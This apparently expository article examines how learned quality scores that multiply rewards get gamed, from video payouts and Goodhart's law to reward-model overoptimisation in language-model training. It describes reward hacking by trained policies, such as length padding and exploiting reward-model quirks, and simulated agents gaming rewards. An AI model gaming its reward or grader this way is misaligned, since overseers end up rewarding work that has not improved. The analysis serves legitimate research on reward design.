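# Gaming learned quality scores that multiply rewards

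## What a learned quality score is and how it multiplies a reward

A learned quality score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a piece of work to estimate how good it is. Engineers fit the model to examples that people have graded, rather than writing the scoring rule by hand. Many organisations use such scores to set the reward for a piece of work. A video platform may pay more per view for videos with a high estimated quality, an advertising auction may multiply each bid by the predicted chance of a click, and a company that trains a language model may multiply the model's reward by another model's grade. A higher score then brings a larger reward whether or not the work has improved. Raising the score without raising the quality is usually called gaming, even when nobody intends it.

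The true quality that the score is meant to estimate is the *target*: how much a lecture teaches its viewers, say. Nobody can read that off a video file, so the payer falls back on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as the share of viewers who watch to the end. A learned quality score is itself a proxy, usually one built out of several cruder ones. The *base reward* is the quantity that the score scales, and the *reward multiplier* is the factor that does the scaling, either the score itself or some function of it (a platform might pay nothing below a score of 0.3, for instance). For a piece of work x with base reward b and score q(x), the reward is

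R = b × q(x).

If t(x) is the target on the same scale, the payer wanted to pay b × t(x), so an error in the score costs the payer b × (q(x) − t(x)). The same error therefore costs more when the base reward is larger. If the score is too high by 0.1, the payer loses $0.10 on a base reward of $1 and $1,000 on a base reward of $10,000.

In a payout scheme, the base reward for a video is its number of views times a fixed rate, and the platform pays the video's maker the base reward times the score.

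In a ranked feed, the score multiplies the reward in two steps. A model predicts how much engagement (clicks, replies, watch time) a post will get, and the platform shows posts with higher predictions to more people. Income from advertising or sales then scales with that exposure. The base reward is what the post would earn from a standard amount of exposure. The formula fits only roughly because a feed sorts posts by score. A tiny increase can move a post above many others with similar scores, while a large increase may change nothing where scores are far apart.

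In AI training, a reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to make some outputs more probable and others less. Suppose a language model scores 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, and an LLM judge (a second language model that grades outputs) rates the clarity of the working between 0 and 1. If the trainer multiplies the two scores, a correct answer with a clarity of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.4, and a wrong answer gets 0 however clear its working is.

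Suppose a platform pays $2 per thousand views, and a video draws 100,000 views, for a base reward of $200. The model correctly scores the video at 0.6, so the maker receives $120. The maker then notices that longer videos score better and pads the next one with four minutes of repetition. That video is otherwise just as good and just as popular, but its score rises to 0.9 and the payout to $180, so the platform pays an extra $60 for padding that adds nothing of value. With a million views, the same padding would earn the maker an extra $600.

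### How a model learns the score

The platform first needs examples with known answers. It might hire raters to watch 10,000 videos and grade each one from 0 to 1; these grades are the *labels*. It then describes every video by a list of *features*, which are measurable properties such as length, sharpness of picture or the share of viewers who finish. *Fitting* the model means searching for the weights that turn features into predictions with the smallest average error against the labels. In the simplest case, a linear model, the prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features:

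q(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A neural network replaces the sum with a far more complex function, but engineers fit it for the same purpose. They then test the model on graded videos that were not used in the fitting, and report how closely its predictions match the labels.

That test measures only how well the predictions match the labels, and only on videos people made before the score affected anyone's pay. The labels can differ from actual quality because raters get tired and have their own tastes. If a platform uses clicks as labels to save money, the labels are even further from quality.

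The last point matters most once the platform pays by the score. In the old data, length may have deserved its weight, because makers with more to teach put in more effort and made longer videos. Once length raises pay, padding a video becomes an easy way to earn more, which weakens the link between length and effort. The score still uses the old weights, even though the videos have changed. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity of this kind can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. A payment rule is one of those institutions.

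The theory of *performative prediction*, which studies predictions that influence what they predict, gives the point an exact form. Call the new model θ, and let φ be whatever model was in place when the engineers gathered their data. D(φ) is the distribution of data that arises under φ, D(θ) the distribution that arises once θ is in use, and Risk(θ, D) the average error of θ on data from D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, then split the error after deployment into two parts:

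Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

This is a tautology, as they note, but a helpful one. The ordinary test on held-out data estimates the first term. The bracketed term is the change in error that deployment itself causes, and the old data generally contain no information about it.

The bracket can also be negative. If a recommendation model predicts that a visitor will like a video, and the platform displays it prominently as a result, the visitor is more likely to click. This raises the model's measured accuracy even though the video is no better than before, so good accuracy figures after launch are weaker evidence than they look.

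In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) calculate how much people will distort their features when a linear model scores them. A statistician fits the model to clean data and publishes it, and people then shift their features to raise their predictions, at a known cost. Suppose that shifting a feature by an amount a costs ca²/2, and that the feature has a positive weight w. Each person gains wa from the shift and does best at a = w/c, which raises the prediction by w²/c. Doubling a feature's weight therefore doubles the manipulation and quadruples the inflation of the score, which Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias.

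In this version everybody inflates by the same amount, so a statistician who knows the costs of manipulation can subtract the excess and predict as well as on clean data. People keep incurring these costs and gain nothing, because anyone who stopped would fall behind. The correction depends heavily on its assumptions, since real costs differ from person to person and the payer rarely knows them. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which such differences make it impossible to remove the bias.

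A more common response is to retrain the model on fresh data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which repeated retraining converges, roughly that behaviour must not respond too strongly to changes in the model. The resulting model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They compare this state to an echo chamber, because the incoming data never contradict the model even though another model might have a smaller error once in use. Retraining also improves the fit only to the labels, so if the labels are clicks, a platform can end up with a model that predicts clicks very well but measures quality poorly.

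### The laws of Goodhart and Campbell

Economists met the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart summed this up in his law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first to refer to the law. In an account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation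 and no deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he states what he calls two pessimistic laws in one sentence: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." Goodhart's wording covers only the loss of a statistical relationship, but Campbell's second law adds that the activity being measured can get worse.

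One of Campbell's examples comes close to a multiplied reward. In Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to pupils who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. When an outside evaluator exposed this, they replied that the only agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and they had delivered it. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lost that value when the scores became the goal.

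The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, and Goodhart credits her with it. She was following Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In both sentences, "target" means the number that people must hit, which is the proxy, not the true quality behind it.

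### Reward models, policies and search

Much of the experimental work on gaming comes from training language models. In that field, a *reward model* is a learned quality score: a model trained on human or machine judgements to score an AI system's output for use as a reward. Typically, trainers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and use these comparisons as labels to fit the model so that the preferred response tends to score higher.

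The *policy* is the system being trained. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and training shifts probability towards responses that earn a high reward. Algorithms do this in different ways. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Researchers compute it by drawing responses from the trained policy, dividing each response's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If a policy could give only two responses and went from choosing them equally often to choosing one of them 90 per cent of the time, the divergence would be about 0.37 (with natural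 logarithms); at 99 per cent it would be about 0.64. Researchers use it to gauge how hard they have optimised. They also subtract a multiple of it from the reward, which keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

*Best-of-n* is a simpler way to optimise without changing the policy. It draws n responses, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. At n = 1 the score has no influence. As n grows, so does the chance of keeping a response that scored highest because of a quirk of the reward model. With either method, optimisation can go so far that the target begins to fall while the score keeps rising, which is called *overoptimisation*.

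A learned quality score can be gamed without any intent to cheat. A person who pads a video knows that the payout exists, has some theory of what the score rewards, and weighs the money against the trouble and the risk of a ban. Best-of-n, by contrast, only sorts a list by score. A training algorithm makes whatever scored well more probable, so padding spreads if it scores well. The trade publication TDWI (2026) describes two familiar cases from simulations in which nobody wanted to deceive the people who had set the reward: a boat-racing agent circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race, and a robot rewarded for moving fast became very tall and fell over.

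Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make a related distinction in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Of their four variants (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), only the adversarial one needs a second agent with goals of its own; selection on an imperfect proxy is enough for the first two. A threat of punishment may deter a person but does not affect a sorting procedure. People also lose something when they manipulate a measure, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, whereas padding carries no penalty in training unless the trainer builds one into the reward.

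The distinction is not perfectly clear, because people also search blindly. A video maker who tries twenty thumbnails and keeps the one that draws the most clicks is doing best-of-n by hand, and may not know why that thumbnail did best.

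## Why selecting on an imperfect score fails

Picking the items with the highest scores is enough to make a learned score misleading, even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose a platform pays writers a base reward of $10 per thousand reads, multiplied by a learned quality score that equals 1 for the median article. The score may be fairly accurate across all articles, but the platform pays the most per read for the highest-scoring ones, whose scores are the most likely to be too high.

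### The four variants

All four of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants can affect this platform.

In the *regressional* variant, the score is quality plus random noise. An article with a very high score is usually better than average, but the noise has usually raised its score too. Its quality therefore tends to be lower than its score, and this happens with any inexact measure.

The *extremal* variant concerns articles unlike those in the training data. Suppose the graded articles ran from 500 to 2,000 words, and quality rose with length over that range. A linear model extends that trend and gives a 10,000-word article an enormous score. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The model may be too simple, because the true relationship was always curved but too slightly to notice in short articles. Or the relationship may change at some point, for instance if most articles above 5,000 words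 are pasted transcripts, whose length has nothing to do with effort. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and treats the extremal one as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language-model training, where strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of those outputs.

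The *causal* variant arises when the platform influences the articles instead of only choosing among existing ones. As with the padded videos, an editor who tells every writer to add 500 words raises the scores without making the articles more informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same example for reward models and the length of answers. In a subtler case, the platform improves something that raises both score and quality, say by giving every writer a research assistant. The articles get better, but the remaining differences in score now come from other things, so the score becomes worse at telling good articles from bad.

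The *adversarial* variant needs another party with its own goal. For example, a publicity agency might draft hundreds of articles and submit only those that both praise its clients and have features the model overrates. Praise and these features are unrelated across all the drafts but occur together among the articles the platform promotes, so by selecting high-scoring articles, the platform also selects praise for the agency's clients. Paying writers by score can also create such a party, because it gives writers who had no interest in the score a reason to raise it.

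### Regressional error when the error multiplies

Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model adds the noise to quality. For a score used as a multiplier, it is often more natural to think of errors as proportions, with one article overrated by half and another underrated by a third. Write the score as

S = V × E,

where V is quality and E is the error factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is also the advice for multiplicative errors in *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019). Suppose log V and log E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. When two independent normal variables add up to a known total, the expected size of each part is proportional to its share of the variance. The variances here are 0.25 and 1, so

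E[log V | log S] = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) × log S = 0.2 × log S.

An article with log S = 2 scores about 7.4 times the median, which puts it in the top 4 per cent. Its expected log V is 0.4, so it is typically worth only about 1.5 times the median. The remaining factor of about 5 is error. On a base reward of $100, the platform pays $740 for an article whose value typically justifies about $150.

Searching harder raises the score much more than the value. The top-scored article out of 1,000 would typically score about 37 times the median but be worth only about twice the median. The best of the 1,000 would be worth about five times the median. Search can also amplify a very small flaw in the score. *The random analyst* (2026), a statistical paper on analysts who search through many candidate results, considers a selection score whose link with any single candidate's error shrinks to zero as the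 data grow. Searching a large enough family of candidates can amplify even this link.

*Embedded Agency* says the regressional variant is the easiest to beat, by using Bayesian reasoning. The platform would pay in proportion to S^0.2 instead of S, so doubling the score would raise the pay by only about 15 per cent. It would need to know the two standard deviations, which requires a sample of articles whose true quality someone has measured carefully. The correction doesn't change the order of the articles, so it fixes the payouts but doesn't improve the choice of articles to promote.

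The figure of 0.2 also assumes that quality and error are independent. If they aren't, the coefficient is (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of log quality, b is the variance of log error and c is their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive this formula for extreme scores when quality varies more than error, which keeps the coefficient positive. In the example, error varies more, and the coefficient is negative when the correlation between log quality and log error is below −0.5. At −0.6, an article that scores 7.4 times the median is typically about 14 per cent worse than the median. This could happen if the model overrated poor articles and underrated good ones.

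The platform may not notice such problems from its own averages. If it pays a bonus to every article above a fixed score, a noisier score can raise the average quality of the articles that qualify, as *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows, even though the mistakes do more harm overall. This can happen when the threshold is low, because more noise makes more articles score below it. If the platform always accepts the same share of articles, extra noise that is independent of quality cannot raise the average.

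### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

A distribution's *tail* describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws and the log-normal distribution of S above are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

The KL penalty that trainers subtract from the reward as a safeguard can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the rewards of the starting policy's outputs have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any reward level and any divergence limit, however small, some policy has an average reward above that level and a divergence below that limit. The proof assumes that a text is built one piece at a time, with no outside randomness, and that the reward depends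 only on the finished text. It does not assume that error and quality are independent. If quality is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies can end up no better than the starting one, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

The log-normal example shows how this works, although its quality is also heavy-tailed. Suppose the platform trains a language model to write articles, and the starting model's articles follow the distribution above. About three in ten billion of them would score above 1,000. If training raises that share to 1 per cent and the model otherwise writes as before, the average score rises from about 1.9 to about 13.9, while average quality rises by about 3 per cent. The KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.16. With a threshold of one million and a probability of one in 100,000, the average score still rises by about 11,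 but the divergence falls to about 0.0007 and the gain in quality almost disappears. The KL penalty grows roughly with the probability of the rare article times the logarithm of how much more common it becomes, and in a heavy tail the score grows faster than that logarithm.

Light tails give a better result. If the reward is the sum of quality and an independent error, both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality under the best policy grows without limit as the trainer relaxes the penalty. Kwa and colleagues therefore looked at the tails of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The distributions looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case on random text. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the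 time would raise a policy's average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the reward models dated from 2024 or earlier.

Bounding the multiplier prevents this particular failure if the whole reward is also bounded. With the score capped at 10, the rare article in the example adds at most 0.1 to the average. In the earlier example of correctness multiplied by clarity, the reward never exceeds 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. But if a platform pays by the read, base reward times score can be heavy-tailed even when the score never exceeds 1, because reads can be heavy-tailed.

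Capping also has drawbacks, since it gives every article above the cap the same multiplier and doesn't correct errors below it. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can itself distort the goal if true value is heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that trades shares for a clipped reward has no reason to care about huge gains or losses. And if the trainer applies a bounded function to the average reward instead of to each reward, the low-divergence policies become attractive again, because further reward adds little to the objective while reducing the divergence still improves it.

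### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how badly selection fails as it becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the score as quality plus an independent error, keep only the top fraction of items by score, and ask whether score and quality still correlate within that fraction. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, the correlation disappears and further selection is useless. In the *strong* form, the correlation becomes negative and further selection does harm.

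If quality and error are both normal, the correlation between score and quality tends to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average quality of the selected items rises and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, average quality rises, falls sharply and eventually returns to that of the unselected pool. If both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail.

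El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the power-law cases that keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. That fraction is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, and in one of their examples, where quality also followed a power law, the harm began only at about one item in four million. They could not solve the case of bounded quality and log-normal error. Their numerical results for it show quality rising, falling and rising again, but they warn that these results may be unreliable.

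Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that error and quality are independent. They also add a benign form, in which the score becomes uninformative among the top items but their quality keeps rising, as with the normal variables above. In one of their examples, the error follows a power law and large errors go with low quality. Quality then falls to zero as selection increases, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Light tails therefore don't guarantee safety when error and quality depend on each other.

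Kwa and colleagues give a simpler example, in which quality is normally distributed and the score is noisy for items of middling quality but exact for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling items with large positive errors. They think this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why experiments have found overoptimisation even though the reward models tested appear to have light tails.

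### When a pair of rewards is hackable

One could ask for a score that never misleads, however anyone optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how much that demands. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

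J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, a change of policy can raise one reward and lower the other.

A model can rank individual articles correctly and still give a higher average score to a worse policy. Suppose investigations are worth 10, explainers 6 and lists 0, and the model scores them 10, 3 and 0, which preserves their order. A policy that always writes explainers has an average score of 3 and an average value of 6. Switching to a policy that writes investigations half the time and lists half the time raises the average score to 5 but lowers the average value to 5.

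Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose the set contains a policy that can be adjusted slightly in every direction without leaving the set. Then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them scores every policy in the set equally. The theorem applies to the set of all policies that assign probabilities to actions, and also to the smaller set of those that come close to the maximum reward. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so on this definition almost any learned score is hackable.

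For a finite set of policies, by contrast, useful unhackable pairs always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values each clean room equally, a reward for only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

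The definition is very strict, as its authors acknowledge. It treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one, and it counts policies that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. A policy that has been optimised past its peak true reward but still beats the base policy does not qualify.

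### The geometry of overoptimisation

Skalse and colleagues show that a bad change of policy exists, but don't explain why training would make it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. Total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a side, then along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

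In a simplified version with two dimensions, a writing model has ten units of effort per article. A unit of depth takes two units of effort and a unit of length takes one. The score is depth plus length, but readers benefit only from depth. Training first raises both equally from zero until the effort runs out, at 3.3 units each. The score can still rise, because giving up one unit of depth frees enough effort for two units of length. Training therefore keeps replacing depth with length until the article has ten units of length and no depth. This raises the score from 6.7 to 10 but reduces the value to readers from 3.3 to 0.

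Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping before the true reward starts to fall. The trainer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when the gain in proxy per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The gain is 1.41 on the way to the limit and 0.45 along it, so training stops at the corner, where depth is highest. The rule guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle, so it can stop too early for some of them. If readers had wanted only length, which is also 45 degrees from the score, stopping at the corner would have given them 3.3 units of length instead of a possible 10.

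In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues on small grids, trees and random environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments as the proxy was optimised. This figure is not an estimate for learned quality scores, because it depends on how they generated their proxies, by blending the true reward with a random one. Early stopping prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Early stopping is no longer guaranteed to prevent the fall if θ, the assumed maximum angle between the true and proxy rewards, is set too small.

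*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, for any amount of information about the true reward, some proxy improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent does disastrously with a proxy unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information.

### Construct validity

In the theory of educational and psychological testing, *construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is supposed to measure. A score can predict its labels almost perfectly and still lack it. Let L be the grade that raters give an article. The total error in the score then has two parts:

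log S − log V = (log S − log L) + (log L − log V).

The test on held-out data covers only the first bracket. Suppose the raters skim, and reward confident prose more than accurate prose. Log quality still has a standard deviation of 0.5, the raters' error has a standard deviation of 1, the model's error has one of 0.1, and all three are independent. The log score then has a correlation of 0.996 with the log grades but only about 0.45 with log quality. An engineer who looked only at the first correlation would think the score nearly perfect.

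Adding raters reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) uses the standard result that averaging J ratings divides this measurement error by √J, so four raters halve it. If all the raters favor confident prose, averaging does not remove that bias, and the paper's estimates of selection accuracy hold only to the extent that the ratings validly measure the underlying ability. One can test for bias directly by changing something that should not matter, for instance by padding an article without adding content, and checking whether the score changes.

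### What the results prove and what they assume

Most of these results prove that a failure is possible under stated conditions but do not estimate how often it happens. Kwa and colleagues show that useless policies with high rewards and low divergence exist, but they think ordinary training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence. The tail theorems describe what happens in the limit as selection becomes stronger. A real model can produce only finitely many texts of limited length, so its rewards are bounded. A heavy tail is therefore an approximation, though it may hold over the range that matters.

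Nearly all the tail results also assume that the score is quality plus an error, and many assume that the error is independent of quality. When the error multiplies quality instead, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the results then apply to average log quality, whereas a platform pays in money. This approach also fails when a score can be zero, because zero has no logarithm.

The calculations for the platform assume that the writers' mix of good and bad work stays the same whatever the payment rule.

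## How multiplication changes the incentives of those who are scored

Writers who know that a score multiplies their pay will change what they write. Suppose a writer can put in real effort e, which improves an article and raises its score, or gaming g, which only raises the score. Each unit of effort adds α to the score and each unit of gaming adds γ. Both become harder the more the writer does, so they cost e²/2 and kg²/2, where a low k means that gaming is cheap. If the article would have scored q₀ anyway, a writer with base reward b ends up with

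b(q₀ + αe + γg) − e²/2 − kg²/2.

The writer does best to increase each activity until another unit costs as much as it earns. Another unit of effort earns bα and costs e, while another unit of gaming earns bγ and costs kg, so the best choices are

e = bα and g = bγ/k.

The platform could instead pay the base reward in full and add a bonus of w times the score. The best choices are then e = wα and g = wγ/k, whatever the base reward.

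Suppose α and γ are both 0.02, k is 0.5 and costs are in dollars. With a base reward of $10, gaming raises the score by 0.008 and the platform overpays by 8 cents. With a base reward of $100, gaming raises the score by 0.08 and the platform overpays by $8. The overpayment is a hundred times larger when the base reward is ten times larger, because the error in the score grows with the reward it multiplies. If the platform instead pays a bonus of $20 times the score, it overpays both writers by 32 cents.

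In this model, writers do two units of gaming for every unit of effort under either rule, so multiplication doesn't shift the balance towards gaming. Under multiplication, the writer with ten times the base reward also puts in ten times the effort. This is a good reason to multiply, because correcting a mistake in an article with ten times as many readers does about ten times as much good, but a fixed bonus gives its writer no extra reason to check the facts.

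The base reward can be gamed too. Suppose a writer can buy fake reads at 70 cents for each dollar of base reward. If the score multiplies the reward, that dollar pays 50 cents at a score of 0.5 and 90 cents at 0.9, so a writer who has gamed the score also has a reason to buy reads. If the score is added instead, buying reads makes money for every writer, because a dollar of base reward pays a full dollar whatever the score.

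### Exploits with a fixed cost, and volume

Some exploits cost the same however much money is at stake. Suppose finding a style that the model overrates costs 40, and using it raises a score from 0.5 to 0.9. If the score multiplies a base reward b, the gain is 0.4b, so the search is profitable only when b exceeds 100, and the largest earners have reason to look for the style first. If the score instead adds a bonus of w times the score, the gain is 0.4w for everyone, so whether the search is profitable doesn't depend on the base reward.

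Small earners can still benefit. If the style works on all of a writer's articles, the writer can spread the cost over them. Fifty articles with a base reward of 10 each would bring a gain of 200. Once somebody sells the recipe for 4, anyone with a base reward above 10 can profit from buying it.

Many poor posts can also earn more than a few good ones if the lowest possible score is above zero. Suppose each post has a base reward of 1 and no score falls below 0.1. Then 200 machine-written posts at 0.1 earn 20 units, while 10 careful posts at 0.9 earn 9. The machine-written posts earn more in total whenever they outnumber the careful ones by more than the ratio of the scores, here nine to one. The danger is greatest in post-to-earn schemes, which pay people for posting. It is smaller where the base reward depends on views, if poor posts draw few views.

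Adding the score instead of multiplying by it makes this problem worse. If each post earned 1 plus its score, the machine-written posts would earn 220 and the careful ones 19. With multiplication, paying nothing for scores below 0.2 would remove the spammer's income, but the spammer could then justify spending up to 40 units to raise all 200 posts to that threshold.

### Multitasking and distortion

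In the model above, gaming never takes time away from real work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom dropped that assumption in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers workers who divide their attention between several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks, stronger rewards for those draw attention away from the rest. A fixed wage can then be better than a bonus, if people do some useful work without the bonus.

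Suppose a platform pays for an article by multiplying its quality score by b, a dollar amount that rises with readership. The writer has ten hours for the article. An hour of research adds 0.02 to the score, and the writer values the enjoyment of it at $1. An hour of gaming adds 0.05 and is no fun. An hour is therefore worth 0.02b + 1 dollars if spent on research and 0.05b dollars if spent on gaming, so the writer spends all ten hours on research if b is below about $33 and all ten on gaming if it is above. As a result, the platform loses the research on its most widely read articles. An additive bonus of less than $33 per point would keep everyone on research.

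George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) measures the mismatch between a performance measure and its goal by the angle θ between two vectors. One vector records how much each activity raises the measure per unit of effort, and the other records how much it raises the true value. If the cost of effort is quadratic and everyone is risk-neutral, the best contract achieves cos²θ of the gain possible with a perfect measure. In the numerical example above, θ is about 55 degrees, so the contract achieves about one third of that gain.

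Suppose an article has a base reward of $100, and the full multiplier leads its writer to make improvements worth $4 to the platform. To raise the score, the writer spends $2 on effort and $4 on gaming. Paying one third as much for each point of score yields improvements worth $1.33 at a total cost of $0.67. No other payment per point of this score gives a larger net gain, though a score that gaming could not raise could give a net gain of $2.

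The base reward doesn't affect the angle, since it lengthens both arrows equally. The platform should therefore make every writer's multiplier one third as sensitive to the score. Karwowski and colleagues give the angle between the proxy and the true reward a similar role in their geometric account, and find that the true reward is less likely to fall when this angle is small.

### Strategic classification

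Computer scientists study a version in which the outcome is acceptance or rejection. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who may then alter the features the rule uses. The Jury wants to classify the original features correctly. The Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it alters the features only if this costs less than 2.

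Their opening example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents can raise it by filling an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants to accept families that originally owned more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.04. No family will buy 50 or more, so the school can set the bar at 150. It then admits exactly the families it wants, although those that started with between 100 and 150 books must buy more to get in.

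For costs like these, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. It works whenever the cost of a change is the value of one function at the new features minus the value of another at the old ones, or zero if that difference is negative. For general costs, even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change improves, in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

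Raising the bar works in the example because every family gains 2 from acceptance. If a multiplied reward made acceptance worth 20 to some families, it would be worth it for them to buy almost 500 extra books, and no single bar would work for every family. A platform has an advantage here because it knows each writer's base reward and can set a separate bar for each reward level, though it usually doesn't know which writers find gaming easy.

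Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They used 15 features and roughly estimated by hand how much changing each one would hurt a spammer, assuming for example that removing a web link loses income but changing the number of words is easy. Their algorithm classified more accurately than a standard linear classifier even when the simulated spammers altered little and the estimates were partly wrong. The labels came from real reviews, but the spammers' changes were calculated from the model, so the test doesn't show how actual spammers would respond.

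### Why a flatter score can be more accurate

Hennessy and Goodhart's model also connects gaming to two standard penalties on a fitted model's weights. *Ridge* regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and *Lasso* the sum of their absolute values. Hennessy and Goodhart show that Ridge is the matching penalty when manipulation costs are quadratic. Lasso matches costs that rise extremely steeply, because everyone then shifts a feature by nearly the same amount, which inflates the score by roughly that amount times the feature's weight.

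Neither penalty is right if the cost of changing a feature depends on the percentage change. For instance, doubling a follower count might cost the same whether it starts at 100 or 100,000, so the larger account inflates its count by far more. When the costs are known, Hennessy and Goodhart propose shifting the features in the training data as people would in response to each candidate set of weights, then testing those weights on the shifted data.

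The problem is harder when people differ in their ability to game. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a payer who wants accurate scores should then respond less to the data than the best predictor would. In the terms used here, let t be an article's quality, h the writer's gaming ability and β the sensitivity of the multiplier to the raw score. The writer games in proportion to what is at stake, so the raw score is

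x = t + bβh,

and the multiplier is βx plus a constant. The payer wants the multiplier to be close to t. If t and h are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, and the payer chooses the best constant, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + b²β⁴.

The first term is the error from passing on too little of the real difference in quality, and the second is the error from gaming.

When b = 1, a naive payer who fits the score to data from before anyone gamed it chooses a sensitivity of β = 1 and gets an average squared error of 1, which is no better than giving everyone the same multiplier. Repeated retraining can settle at a sensitivity of about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best sensitivity is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

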